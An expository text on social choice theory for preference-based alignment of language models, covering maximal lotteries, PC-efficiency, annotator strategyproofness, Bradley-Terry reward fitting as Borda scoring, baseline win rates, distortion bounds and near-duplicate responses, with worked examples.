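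Expansion says that an option chosen from each of two menus is also chosen from the combined menu, which includes mixtures of options from the two. If p is unbeaten by x and by y, convexity ensures that no mixture of x and y beats it either. Brandl and Brandt also prove a converse. Any continuous way of choosing from convex menus that satisfies both requirements picks the unbeaten lotteries under some continuous and convex preference relation, which need not be transitive.

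### What "unbeaten" does not mean

A policy can be unbeaten without beating any other policy. A maximal lottery ties with itself, and its margin against itself is an average of its margins against the responses it uses. None of those margins is negative, so they must all be zero, which means it wins exactly half its comparisons against each response it uses. If it uses every response, as in the cycle of Ruth, Omar and Lena, it ties with every policy. The budget mixture beats only D and mixtures that include D.

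A maximal lottery doesn't rank the remaining options either, and its probabilities are not quality scores. C has four times B's weight in the budget mixture but loses to B by 55 delegates to 45.

When the lottery mixes and there are no ties, every response in it loses at least one majority contest. Liu and colleagues give a striking example, with these win probabilities for the row's response against the column's:

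| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| y₂ | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| y₃ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| y₄ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The only maximal lottery gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ a probability of one third each and y₄ a probability of zero. Although y₁ and y₄ each win one contest and lose two, and y₄ beats y₁, the lottery includes y₁ because it is the only response that beats y₂.

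The guarantee also applies before the draw. Once a mixed policy has produced its answer, a majority may well prefer a different one.

The guarantee also doesn't protect particular groups, because it concerns the pooled population. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three models and two groups of users. English speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3 and model 1 to model 3, each by 80 percent to 20. Spanish speakers split the same way on the first two comparisons but prefer model 3 to model 1 by 80 percent to 20, which makes a cycle. If English speakers are 51 percent of users, model 1 beats both others and receives all the weight. If they are 49 percent, model 3 narrowly beats model 1, and the formula for three responses gives the models 49.5, 1.0 and 49.5 percent. A two-point change in the mix of users would therefore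 give English speakers their least favourite model about half the time.

In votes from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, the maximal lottery put all its weight on one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did noticeably worse in some languages. Khalaf and colleagues propose a "robust lottery", which maximises the lowest win rate that any group can expect. It spread its weight over four models and raised that minimum, but some other choice beats it in the pooled votes.

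### Separate prompts and limited policies

If a developer can choose any lottery at each prompt, they can consider each prompt separately. The overall margin is an average of the margins at each prompt, so a policy that is unbeaten at every prompt is unbeaten overall. A policy that is unbeaten overall must also be unbeaten at every prompt that users actually send. If it lost to some lottery at one of these prompts, a rival policy with that lottery there and the same behaviour everywhere else would beat it overall.

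Which policy is unbeaten depends on which policies are available. If the only options are A, B and C, the pure policies from the earlier cycle that were each Ruth's favourite on one of three prompts, the unbeaten choice is to pick one at random with equal probability. But the combined policy, which gives Ruth's favourite answer to every prompt, would beat that choice 83 percent of the time, counting a tie as half a win. It would win whenever the random choice was one of the two weaker policies for that prompt, and tie otherwise.

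Dudík and colleagues define the von Neumann winner for a limited class by treating each whole policy as a single option and averaging its margin against each other policy over prompts. The winner is a probability distribution over policies that ties with or beats every policy in the class. The minimax argument guarantees that one exists for any finite class, but "unbeaten" here means only that no policy in the class, or mixture of them, beats it.

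Language models with a fixed design also form a limited class. Averaging the parameters of two models doesn't average their answer probabilities, so the class is not convex in the sense the existence proof needs. So there may be no single unbeaten model, even though a random choice among several is unbeaten.

Solving each prompt separately is difficult because most prompts have few comparisons or none. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, study how to choose among existing models when the best mixture depends on the prompt, task or user group. They train a function to predict the mixture from this context, so that data from other contexts can help where data is scarce. They also add a penalty to the game that makes the solution unique and limits how far it can move when the estimated margins change. This prevents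 jumps like the one between 49 and 51 percent English speakers, but the mixture may lose slightly to some rivals in the original game.

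## Improvements everyone accepts and honest reporting

Some annotators may object to a new policy even when it wins most comparisons in the population. A developer who wants no objections could choose to replace a policy only when the new one PC-dominates it.

A lottery is PC-efficient if no other lottery PC-dominates it. For Ruth, Hugh and Joan, always answering b is not PC-efficient, because an even chance of a or c PC-dominates it. Every maximal lottery p is PC-efficient, which takes two lines to prove:

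- If some q PC-dominated p, then q would also beat p in the population, so M(q, p) > 0.
- But p is maximal, so M(p, q) ≥ 0 and therefore M(q, p) ≤ 0, a contradiction.

A PC-efficient lottery need not be maximal. Two of the three annotators prefer a to b, two prefer a to c, and all prefer a to d, so the maximal lottery always selects a. An even chance of a or c loses to that lottery but is also PC-efficient. Aziz and colleagues prove that a lottery is PC-efficient exactly when it is maximal under some set of positive weights for the annotators. For example, if Hugh's preferences count twice, no lottery beats the even chance of a or c.

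### The shape of the efficient set

Aziz and colleagues also show that the set of PC-efficient lotteries is never empty and always connected, which means one can move from any efficient lottery to any other by gradually changing the probabilities without leaving the set. But the set isn't always convex, so a mixture of two efficient lotteries can be inefficient.

For example, suppose we leave out d and replace Joan with Omar, who ranks the responses b, c, a. Ruth still ranks them a, b, c, and Hugh c, b, a. Always answering a is efficient because any change would make Ruth worse off, and always answering c is efficient because any change would make Hugh worse off. But answering a or c with equal probability is inefficient, because Ruth and Hugh are indifferent between this mixture and always answering b, and Omar prefers b. A developer who tosses a coin to choose between two efficient policies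 can therefore end up with an inefficient one.

Efficiency under PC dominance also depends on the exact probabilities. In another example, an even chance of a or d PC-dominates an even chance of b or c, but a mixture of 25 percent b and 75 percent c is efficient. The efficient set can even have curved sides. Under stochastic dominance, by contrast, efficiency depends only on which responses have a positive probability.

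Rules designed with other aims often choose outcomes that are not PC-efficient. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (Becker, Brandt and Rammohan, 2026) discusses a well-known rule for distributing n objects among n people by lottery. The rule is efficient by stochastic dominance, but in simulations there was another assignment that everyone strictly PC-preferred in more than a quarter of cases with four people and more than 90 percent of cases with seven. These rates don't carry over to language models, because each person in the assignment problem cares only about their own object, whereas annotators judge a policy they all share.

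### A circle of unanimous improvements

Aziz and colleagues left open whether a series of unanimous improvements can always lead from an inefficient lottery to an efficient one. Brandt and colleagues showed that it can't always do so. Their example has eight annotators and five responses, a to e, which are unrelated to the earlier ones. The table gives each annotator's margin for the new lottery at three successive replacements. "a/b" means an even chance of a or b, and likewise for "d/e".

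| Annotator | Ranking | c replaces a/b | d/e replaces c | a/b replaces d/e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b, d, c, a, e | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 2 | a, e, c, b, d | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 3 | d, c, a, b, e | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | e, c, a, b, d | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | b, d, e, c, a | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 6 | a, e, d, c, b | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 7 | b, e, d, c, a | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 8 | a, d, e, c, b | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Average | | +0.25 | +0.5 | +0.125 |

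The three replacements return the developer to a/b, yet every annotator has strictly gained from one of them and lost from none. This could not happen if the annotators maximised expected utility, because each replacement would raise the sum of their expected utilities.

Unanimous improvements also never lead out of the circle. Annotators 1 and 2 have almost opposite rankings and agree only that b is better than d and a is better than e. If we add their margins for a new lottery against a/b, their disagreements cancel, and any probability of d or e makes the sum negative. One of them would then object, so the new lottery can use only a, b and c. Annotator 1 objects if a is more likely than b, and annotator 2 objects if b is more likely than a, so the only possible change is to move equal amounts of probability from a and b to c. By the same kind of argument with other annotators, the only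 possible move from c is towards d/e, and the only one from d/e is back towards a/b. A developer who takes smaller and smaller steps might never complete the circle, but every lottery along the way is inefficient.

A procedure that replaces a policy whenever a new one PC-dominates it can therefore run forever. The developer couldn't detect this from win rates, since the three replacements win 62.5, 75 and 56.25 percent of comparisons with their predecessors. Keeping a list of past policies would expose the repetition but wouldn't show how to end it. An even chance of a or d is a maximal lottery for these eight people, and so PC-efficient, but five of them would object to moving there from a/b. The developer can't reach any PC-efficient policy from this starting point without overruling at least one person.

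The developer could also require each replacement to stochastically dominate the old policy for every annotator. Stochastic dominance is transitive, so such improvements cannot cycle, and Aziz and colleagues give a fast method for finding an improvement that cannot itself be improved in this way. But this test is much stricter, and none of the three replacements in the table would pass it. Brandt and colleagues built their example to prove a point, so it is not evidence of how often a real series of policies would get stuck.

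### When it pays to lie

So far the annotators' rankings have been honest. Consider a rule that takes everybody's ranking and returns a lottery. The rule is PC-strategyproof if

φᵢ(p, p′) ≥ 0 for every annotator i,

where p is the lottery that results when i is honest, p′ is the lottery that results when i reports some other ranking, and the other reports stay the same. In other words, nobody can get a lottery they PC-prefer by lying.

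Choosing the maximal lottery fails this test. Suppose that two annotators share Ruth's ranking (a, b, c), two share Omar's (b, c, a), and one has Lena's (c, a, b). The majorities form a cycle, and the maximal lottery assigns probabilities of 60, 20 and 20 percent to a, b and c. If one of the two who agree with Omar reports Lena's ranking instead, the probabilities become 20, 20 and 60 percent. This annotator's favourite response, b, keeps its probability of 20 percent even though they ranked it last, and their least favourite, a, falls from 60 to 20 percent. Their margin for the new lottery over the original is 0.32.

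The lie works because it changes the size of the majorities. The probability of a is proportional to the margin between b and c, and the lie shrinks that margin from three votes to one.

Brandt and colleagues note that, under a mild tie-breaking rule, such a lie can succeed only if the honest and dishonest reports both lead to mixtures. Nobody can gain by misreporting if one response beats all the others by majority, but somebody usually can if every response loses to another by majority.

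Other rules don't solve the problem. Call a rule Condorcet-consistent if it always chooses the Condorcet winner when there is one, anonymous if it treats annotators alike, and neutral if it treats responses alike. Brandt and colleagues prove three impossibility theorems for four or more responses:

- No Condorcet-consistent rule is PC-strategyproof. The proof covers every odd number of annotators from five up.
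- No anonymous, neutral and PC-efficient rule is PC-strategyproof. The proof covers every number of annotators from three up except four and six.
- No anonymous, neutral and PC-efficient rule satisfies strict PC-participation, which requires that taking part always makes an annotator strictly better off than staying away, unless the result without them was already as good as possible for them.

The short proof of the third theorem starts with ten annotators. Six rank a first, and each of them puts b, c and d in a different order. Two rank b first and a second, two rank c first and a second, and the two annotators in each pair order the last two responses differently. Since b and c have symmetrical support, the rule must make them equally likely. But choosing a with certainty PC-dominates any lottery that gives b and c the same positive probability or gives d any probability, so the rule must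 choose a with certainty.

An eleventh annotator joins and ranks the responses d, a, b, c. Strict participation requires that this person gain from joining, so d must become more likely than b and c combined. A twelfth then joins and ranks them d, a, c, b. Support for b, c and d is now symmetrical, so by the same argument as before, the rule must again choose a with certainty. The twelfth annotator preferred the previous lottery, which gave d extra probability, and so is worse off for taking part.

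With three responses, each kind of honesty is compatible with efficiency. If there are no tied majorities, one rule chooses the response that beats both others, or gives each response a one-third chance if the majorities cycle. This rule is PC-strategyproof, PC-efficient and Condorcet-consistent. In the five-annotator example, it gives the three responses equal chances whether or not the annotator lies, but always answering b would beat that mixture 57 percent of the time. Brandt and colleagues construct a different rule that combines PC-efficiency with strict participation.

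With two responses, majority rule is enough to give nobody a reason to lie. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, obtain a similar result for people who maximise expected utility. If every query offers two options and utilities are linear in known features, nobody gains by lying when each query is voted on separately.

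Random dictatorship, which selects a random annotator's favourite response, is PC-strategyproof and satisfies strict participation for any number of responses, but it can be inefficient. For example, if three annotators rank the responses a, b, c, one ranks them b, a, c and one ranks them c, a, b, it selects a with only 60 percent probability. The three who rank a first would prefer to get a for certain, and the other two are indifferent.

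### Taking part never hurts

Maximal lotteries do satisfy ordinary PC-participation, which requires only that no annotator be worse off for taking part. Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer (2015), in *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation*, give a proof that works for any SSB utility functions. Let p be the maximal lottery when annotator i takes part, and p′ the maximal lottery when i stays away. Then

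φᵢ(p, p′) = (everyone's total margin for p over p′) + (everyone else's total margin for p′ over p).

The two terms add up to i's own margin, because the second cancels the other annotators' share of the first. The first term is at least zero because nothing beats p when everyone is counted. The second is at least zero because nothing beats p′ when i is left out. So i's margin is at least zero.

The same argument works for a group that joins together. The members' margins add up to at least zero, so some members may lose, but not all of them. Moulin proved in 1988 that no Condorcet-consistent rule that always picks a single response can guarantee even this. Randomising therefore removes one classic reason for voters to abstain, though it doesn't remove the reasons to lie. An annotator may gain nothing by taking part, for example when one response beats all the others by too much for a single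 ranking to change the result.

### Annotators who judge only a few pairs

These theorems about incentives assume that annotators submit complete rankings and care which policy results. But most paid annotators judge only some pairs of responses, and they may not care about the resulting policy.

The two-line proof that maximal lotteries are PC-efficient uses only population margins, so a developer who knows what share of people prefer each option in every pair can find a PC-efficient policy without knowing anyone's ranking. Checking whether another policy is PC-efficient still requires linked judgements, as does testing for PC-dominance.

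The participation guarantee doesn't carry over. The five annotators in the earlier example have a maximal lottery of 60 percent a, 20 percent b and 20 percent c. A sixth annotator with Omar's ranking joins, sees only the pair b and c, and truthfully picks b. The share that prefers b to c rises from four fifths to five sixths, and the other shares stay the same. The maximal lottery becomes 62.5 percent a, 18.75 percent b and 18.75 percent c. By answering honestly, the sixth annotator has made a, their least favourite response, more likely and both of the others less likely. The theorem would have ruled this out if the annotator had submitted the whole ranking.

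An annotator with a stake in the policy would have done better to pick c, so annotators can be tempted to lie even when they don't give complete rankings. This temptation isn't specific to pairwise comparison either. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study annotators who each want to raise their own expected reward. They show that a single strategic annotator can make one existing method's policy almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something that nobody, including that annotator, cares about. They also prove that in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k annotators achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward. These results matter most when the comparisons come from users or campaigners who care how the model behaves.

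Some remedies check answers against the facts. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) gives more weight to workers whose reports later prove accurate. This works for questions about traffic because road sensors eventually supply the answer, but there is no such check on which of two responses to a grieving person was better.

For annotators who work only for the fee, carelessness is a bigger concern than strategic answers. In *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an inattentive annotator picks either response with equal probability, and the company can't observe how much effort anyone makes. The paper proposes checking whether annotators are consistent with themselves and paying bonuses accordingly.

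Careless judgements do little harm to a maximal lottery if they are equally common on every pair. If 20 percent of judgements on each pair are coin tosses, a true preference share of 80 percent becomes 74 percent, and every margin shrinks by a fifth. Because all the margins shrink by the same proportion, the maximal lottery stays the same, although the developer needs more comparisons to find it. If annotators are more careless with some pairs than others, perhaps because the responses are long, the margins shrink unevenly and the lottery can change.

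## What a scalar reward adds and what it loses

Fitting a reward and counting wins can rank responses differently even when they use the same comparisons. For example, if three of five annotators share Ruth's ranking of the responses to the prompt about a loss (a, b, c) and two share Omar's (b, c, a), then three prefer a to b, three prefer a to c, and all five prefer b to c. The maximal lottery always chooses a, because a majority prefers a to each of the others. A Bradley-Terry fit to the same shares, with every pair compared equally often, gives b a reward of 0.31, a 0 and c −1.24. It ranks b first and predicts that 42 percent of people prefer a to b, when 60 percent do.

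### The fit ranks responses by Borda score

To see where the fitted order comes from, assume unlimited comparisons at one prompt. The developer draws both responses in each pair independently from a distribution μ, and every response can have any reward. If r(y) rises slightly, the average loss changes at the rate

μ(y) Σ μ(z) [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)], summed over all z.

At the minimum this rate is zero for every response, so

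Σ μ(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ μ(z) P(y ≻ z).

The right side is y's Borda score, its probability of beating a response drawn from μ. The left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning* for reward models trained on the preferences of people who disagree. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Zermelo in 1929.

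In the example, the Borda scores are 63 percent for response b, 57 for response a and 30 for response c. Response b scores highest because everyone prefers it to c, while two annotators prefer c to a. But if c makes up less than 20 percent of the sampled responses, response a scores higher than b, even though the annotators' preferences are the same. The maximal lottery selects response a in either case.

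A Borda score rewards broad acceptability. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests this could be one reason trained models sound like a safe average of everyone's views, though this is conjecture. The voting rule also depends on how developers prepare the data. Halpern and colleagues note that some developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. The fit then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. Response a comes first under this rule. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) designs loss functions that correspond to other voting rules.

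Real reward models can't set each response's reward independently, because they compute rewards from features of the text. Nasipuri and colleagues give an example with three responses at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line. If the reward is linear in position, the middle response can never come first. If the only feature were how religious a response is, a linear model could not rank response b first, even if every annotator did. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a linear Bradley-Terry fit can reverse a unanimous preference, which the unrestricted fit never does.

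### When the two rules agree

Expected reward and win probability rank all lotteries in the same way when the margins are differences of utilities:

M(x, y) = k(u(x) − u(y)), for some positive constant k.

M(p, q) is then proportional to the difference in expected utility, U(p) − U(q), as in the earlier expected-utility entries, so the two rules always give the same winner.

This condition is also necessary. Suppose the two rules agree on every pair of lotteries, and fix a lottery q that gives every response a positive probability. As functions of p, M(p, q) and U(p) − U(q) are both linear and always have the same sign, so one must be a positive multiple of the other. Swapping p and q flips the sign of both, so the multiple doesn't depend on which lottery is fixed.

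This means margins must add up along a chain. If 60 percent prefer a to b and 70 percent prefer b to c, the margins are 0.2 and 0.4, so the margin of a over c must be 0.6, meaning 80 percent prefer a to c. The Bradley-Terry model requires 77.8 percent. The two conditions give nearly the same result when rewards are close and differ more as the gaps grow.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, ranking by expected reward and ranking by pairwise preference always agree on single responses. They also agree on the best policy when a developer can choose any policy, because always giving the response with the highest reward maximises expected reward, and no other policy is preferred to it more than half the time. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove a more general version of this second result in *Preference learning made easy*. The two rules can disagree when a developer has to choose between imperfect policies,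 which is usually the case.

### The policy that wins more often and does worse

Consider two policies whose responses have true rewards, with choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Policy S always earns 0. Policy R earns 3 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. R's expected reward is 1.8 − 4 = −2.2, so S is better by 2.2. But R beats S with probability

0.6 × σ(3) + 0.4 × σ(−10) = 0.572.

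R wins 57 percent of comparisons because its good answer nearly always beats S's answer, and its bad answer counts only as a loss. If the bad answer's reward fell from −10 to −1,000, R's expected reward would fall to −398.2, but its win probability would still be 57 percent. The main objection to choosing policies by win probability is that it ignores the size of losses.

Defenders of the rule can reply that binary labels don't record how bad a loss is either. A rejected mediocre answer and a rejected dangerous answer each count as one loss. The Bradley-Terry model can estimate the size of a loss only by assuming that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and that the error rate follows a logistic curve.

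If that assumption is right, a developer can use the labels to tell whether S has the higher expected reward. It does whenever R's bad answer is worth less than −4.5, and people would choose such an answer over S's less than 1.1 percent of the time. If the bad answer won none of about 270 comparisons, the developer could be 95 percent confident that its win rate is below that threshold. Measuring the bad answer's reward is much harder because wins can be so rare. An answer worth −10 beats S's about once in 22,000 direct comparisons, and one worth −20 about once in 485 million. The developer could instead add up smaller gaps between intermediate answers, but this relies even more on the assumed curve.

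A little annotator carelessness is enough to reverse the result. Suppose annotators toss a coin in 5 percent of comparisons and the developer compares each of R's answers only with S's. The bad answer now wins 2.5 percent of the time, so a Bradley-Terry fit gives it a reward of −3.66, while the good answer's reward falls to 2.59. R's expected reward becomes +0.09, so the fitted rewards now favour R, as its win probability does. That probability falls only from 57.2 to 56.8 percent.

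Fitted rewards also fail to reflect how strongly people like or dislike a response when this varies between people. Suppose 60 percent of people value a single response R at 3 and 40 percent value it at −10, and R is again compared with an answer that everyone values at 0. People choose R 57 percent of the time, so the fit gives it a reward of +0.29, although its average value is −2.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a realistic case, a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. If mentioning the grant lowers utility by 1 for 80 percent of users and raises it by 10 for the others, it raises average utility by 1.2. Optimising either the fitted reward or the win probability would still remove the mention. Using a model trained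 by least squares on people's actual utilities would keep it, because that model recovers the average.

More data of the same kind doesn't solve this. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that even with two annotators, two responses and exact preference shares, every method's estimate can be arbitrarily far from the annotators' average reward. According to Halpern and colleagues, we can identify average rewards from the shares only if the probability of choosing one response over another rises linearly with the difference in their rewards.

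The size of the gaps can even depend on how a developer builds the pairs. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, study a common procedure in which a model writes N responses and the best one becomes the winner of a recorded comparison. In the version that is easiest to analyse, the loser is a separate draw from the same model. The fitted reward is then

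r(y) = log(probability that y is the best of N / probability that the model writes y),

up to a constant. This always preserves the true order of the responses, but the gaps depend on N and on the model. The table applies the formula to four equally likely responses that an annotator ranks a, b, c, d.

| Response | Reward with N = 2 | Reward with N = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.56 | 1.01 |
| b | 0.22 | 0.02 |
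| c | −0.29 | −1.45 |
| d | −1.39 | −4.16 |

Suppose one policy always answers c, and a second answers a 55 percent of the time and d otherwise. The first policy has the higher expected reward when N is 2, but the second does when N is 4, although the annotator and the ranking are the same. In the versions that developers more often use, the loser comes from the same N responses as the winner, and the best fit has no finite rewards unless something limits their size. With such a limit, the rewards approach those of the simpler versions as N grows.

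The objection is therefore a sound criticism of win probability, but a reward fitted to the same labels is an unreliable fix. It works only if people broadly agree about which answers are bad and their mistakes follow the curve the reward model assumes. Someone worried about rare disasters needs to measure severity directly, for example with ratings of harm or the stated payments that Whitfill and Slocum collected.

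### Win rate against a fixed baseline

Many evaluations use a compromise. They compare every policy with the same baseline policy μ and rank the policies by W(p, μ), their probability of beating it. This needs no fitted reward and can never produce a cycle, because

W(p, μ) = Σ p(x) W(x, μ), summed over all x.

Against a fixed baseline, each response has a fixed Borda score, and a policy's win rate is the average score of its responses. Win rate is therefore a form of expected utility in which the baseline determines the utilities.

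The choice of baseline can decide the ranking. The table uses the lotteries p, q and r that formed a cycle under Ruth's ranking. Policy p always answers c, q randomises between a and d, and r randomises between b and d.

| Baseline | p's win rate | q's win rate | r's win rate | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 50% | 40% | 60% | r, p, q |
| q | 60% | 50% | 48% | p, q, r |
| r | 40% | 52% | 50% | q, r, p |
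| Always a | 0% | 20% | 0% | q, then p and r tied |
| Always d | 100% | 70% | 80% | p, r, q |

With p, q and r as baselines, each policy comes first once and last once. The last two rows suggest why. Only excellent answers win against an excellent baseline, so gambling on a helps, whereas almost any decent answer wins against a poor baseline, so it is better to avoid the worst answer. Two laboratories that report win rates against different baselines could honestly disagree about which model is better.

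The Bradley-Terry model doesn't remove this dependence. With the earlier rewards of 9, 6, 3 and 0, using p, q and r in turn as the baseline gives the same three rankings as in the table.

Zhang and Ranganath argue that only win rates respect preference data. They consider any method that gives a policy a single score, based on a set of prompts and a baseline they call the "anchor", and they impose two conditions. When the prompt and both responses are fixed, the score must be an increasing function h of the probability that people prefer the policy's response to the anchor's. When any of these varies, the score must be the average across cases, weighted by how often each occurs. The only methods that meet both conditions average h(P(y ≻ z)) over the prompts, the policy's responses y and the anchor's responses z.

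This rules out some common measures, such as a model's accuracy at ranking stored pairs of responses, which takes no account of how often the model would write them. But Zhang and Ranganath's conditions allow both win probability and expected reward, because h can be any increasing function. If h leaves probabilities unchanged, the result is the ordinary win rate, and R beats S with 57 percent. If h is the logit, the inverse of the logistic function, the result under the Bradley-Terry model is the difference in expected reward, and R loses by 2.2. A developer therefore still has to decide how much more a heavy defeat should count than a narrow one.

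### How much average utility each method can lose

Another way to judge the methods is by how well off they leave people on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). Utilities differ between people, but β is the same for everyone, and a larger β means people choose the response with lower utility less often. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy the method chooses, for the population that makes this ratio largest. The main results assume unlimited comparisons.

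The bound for maximal lotteries has a short proof. Let ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β, which is the average slope of the logistic curve between 0 and β. The curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is ¼, and it flattens from there. It follows that for any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(β(u − v)) − ½ ≤ β(u/4 − ℓv).

Now let p be a maximal lottery and q the policy with the highest average utility. Averaging the inequality over people and over draws from p and q gives W(p, q) − ½ ≤ β(U(p)/4 − ℓU(q)), where U is average utility. Since q doesn't beat p, the left side is at least zero, and therefore

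U(q)/U(p) ≤ 1/(4ℓ) = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

No method can guarantee more from one comparison per person. Suppose β is 4.6, so people choose the best possible response over the worst 99 percent of the time. Suppose also that 18.7 percent of people value one response at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values that response at 0 and the others at 0.1. Every pair then splits 50–50, so no method can tell from the comparisons which response is special. But its average utility is 0.187, compared with 0.081 for each of the others, a ratio of 2.3. Weakening the majority's preference, and adjusting the size of the minority to keep the splits even, brings the ratio up to the bound of 2.34.

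Without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, reward training chooses the response with the highest Borda score, which has a weaker guarantee than maximal lotteries. Gölz and colleagues showed that its distortion is at most the square of the bound for maximal lotteries. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) improved this to twice the maximal lottery bound when β is large and all pairs count equally. The table shows the share of the highest possible average utility that each method's bound guarantees, using the better of the two results for the Borda winner.

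| β | Best response chosen over worst | Maximal lottery | Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 92% | 85% |
| 2 | 88% | 76% | 58% |
| 4.6 | 99% | 43% | 21% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 20% | 10% |

For large β, the gap between the two guarantees is real, since Gölz and colleagues found populations where the Borda winner's distortion is close to β, about twice the maximal lottery's limit. Both guarantees get worse as people make fewer mistakes, because it is harder to tell from reliable choices how much anyone cares. Alipour and Goyal also show that part of the maximal lottery's advantage comes from randomising. When β is large, any rule that picks a single response using only margins rounded to a fixed precision has a distortion of at least about 0.625β, compared with 0.5β for maximal lotteries. But randomising alone doesn't guarantee low distortion, since random dictatorship's distortion grows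 in proportion to the number of responses.

The gap between the methods widens when the policy has to stay close to a reference model. In an example adapted from Gölz and colleagues, with β at 4.6, 96 percent of people value responses x, y and z at 0.22, 0 and 1, and the other 4 percent value them at 0, 1 and 0. About 70 percent of people prefer x to y, but 4.9 percent prefer y to z and only 4.6 percent prefer x to z. If nearly all the comparisons involve z, the fitted reward is therefore higher for y than for x. This does no harm if the policy can always answer z. But if the reference model almost never produces z, the policy has to choose mainly between x and y, and reward training moves it towards y, whose average utility is 0.04 compared with 0.21 for x.

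Gölz and colleagues prove that in such cases the distortion of reward training can grow exponentially with β. If the developer doesn't draw the two responses in each pair independently, the distortion can be unlimited. They warn that this could affect Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by Bradley-Terry scores and compares new and highly ranked models more often than others. A maximal lottery restricted to policies near the reference model keeps its original guarantee, relative to the best policy under the same restriction. Gölz and colleagues leave open how reward training performs when the comparisons come from the reference model, which would avoid the mismatch in the example.

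These bounds don't answer the objection about severity. If we rescale the rewards of R and S so that −10 becomes 0 and 3 becomes 1, S is worth 0.77 and R is worth 0.6, so R achieves 78 percent of S's average utility. If the bad answer is worth −1,000 instead of −10, R still achieves 60 percent, even though it gives a catastrophic answer 40 percent of the time. The scale starts at the worst response, so a policy can achieve a large fraction of the maximum and still have a large chance of disaster. The bounds also require one person's utilities to be comparable with another's, an assumption that pairwise comparison was meant to avoid.

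An average can also hide poor results for particular groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to many overlapping groups by letting the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person and measuring utility with held-out ratings. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that approximates one maximal lottery for everyone. Even 1.28 is small, which suggests that ordinary disagreements may be much milder than those in the proofs.

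### Duplicate and near-duplicate responses

Language models often write the same answer in slightly different words, so a sample of responses may contain many near-copies. Voting theorists call near-identical options clones. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding a copy of one option doesn't affect how the others fare.

Borda scores fail this test. In the opening example, b has the highest reward when a, b and c are sampled equally often. If we add three exact copies of b, for six responses in total, and count comparisons between copies as ties, b's Borda score is 57 percent and a's is 58 percent, so a has the highest reward. b loses first place because most of its opponents are now a or its own copies, so its easy wins over c count for less. Adding copies of c instead would help b.

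Maximal lotteries are independent of exact clones. A copy ties with the original and has the same margin against everything else, so the original's probability can be divided between them in any proportion without affecting the other responses. In the example, the lottery returns a, however many copies of b or c there are.

Near-copies are more troublesome. If 50.1 percent of people prefer a to b, the maximal lottery always returns a. Now add b′, a slightly better wording of b that 50.1 percent prefer to a and a small majority prefers to b. The lottery now always returns b′, although hardly anyone's preferences distinguish b from b′. Halpern and colleagues point out that this can happen however close the copies are. This jump depends on a nearly tied vote, whereas extra copies can change a Borda ranking even when every majority is clear, as three copies of b did with majorities of 60 percent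 or more.

Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, looked for near-clones in Scottish local elections, small deliberating groups and figure-skating judges' scores. The closer two candidates were to being clones, the less often removing one of them changed the winner, especially under rules that are independent of exact clones. Delemazure tested other voting rules, not maximal lotteries, so the results are only indirect evidence that maximal lotteries would behave the same way.

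Reward fitting can also be made less sensitive to near-copies. Procaccia and colleagues weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the sample. Near-copies split their part of the space, so each has less influence. Adding a near-copy then changes the fitted rewards very little, provided that people value similar responses similarly. In a test with language models as annotators, cloned answers affected the standard fit significantly more than the weighted one. However, the developer has to choose a measure of similarity and decide which differences matter. A program may treat two medical answers as almost identical when they differ by one word, such as "not".

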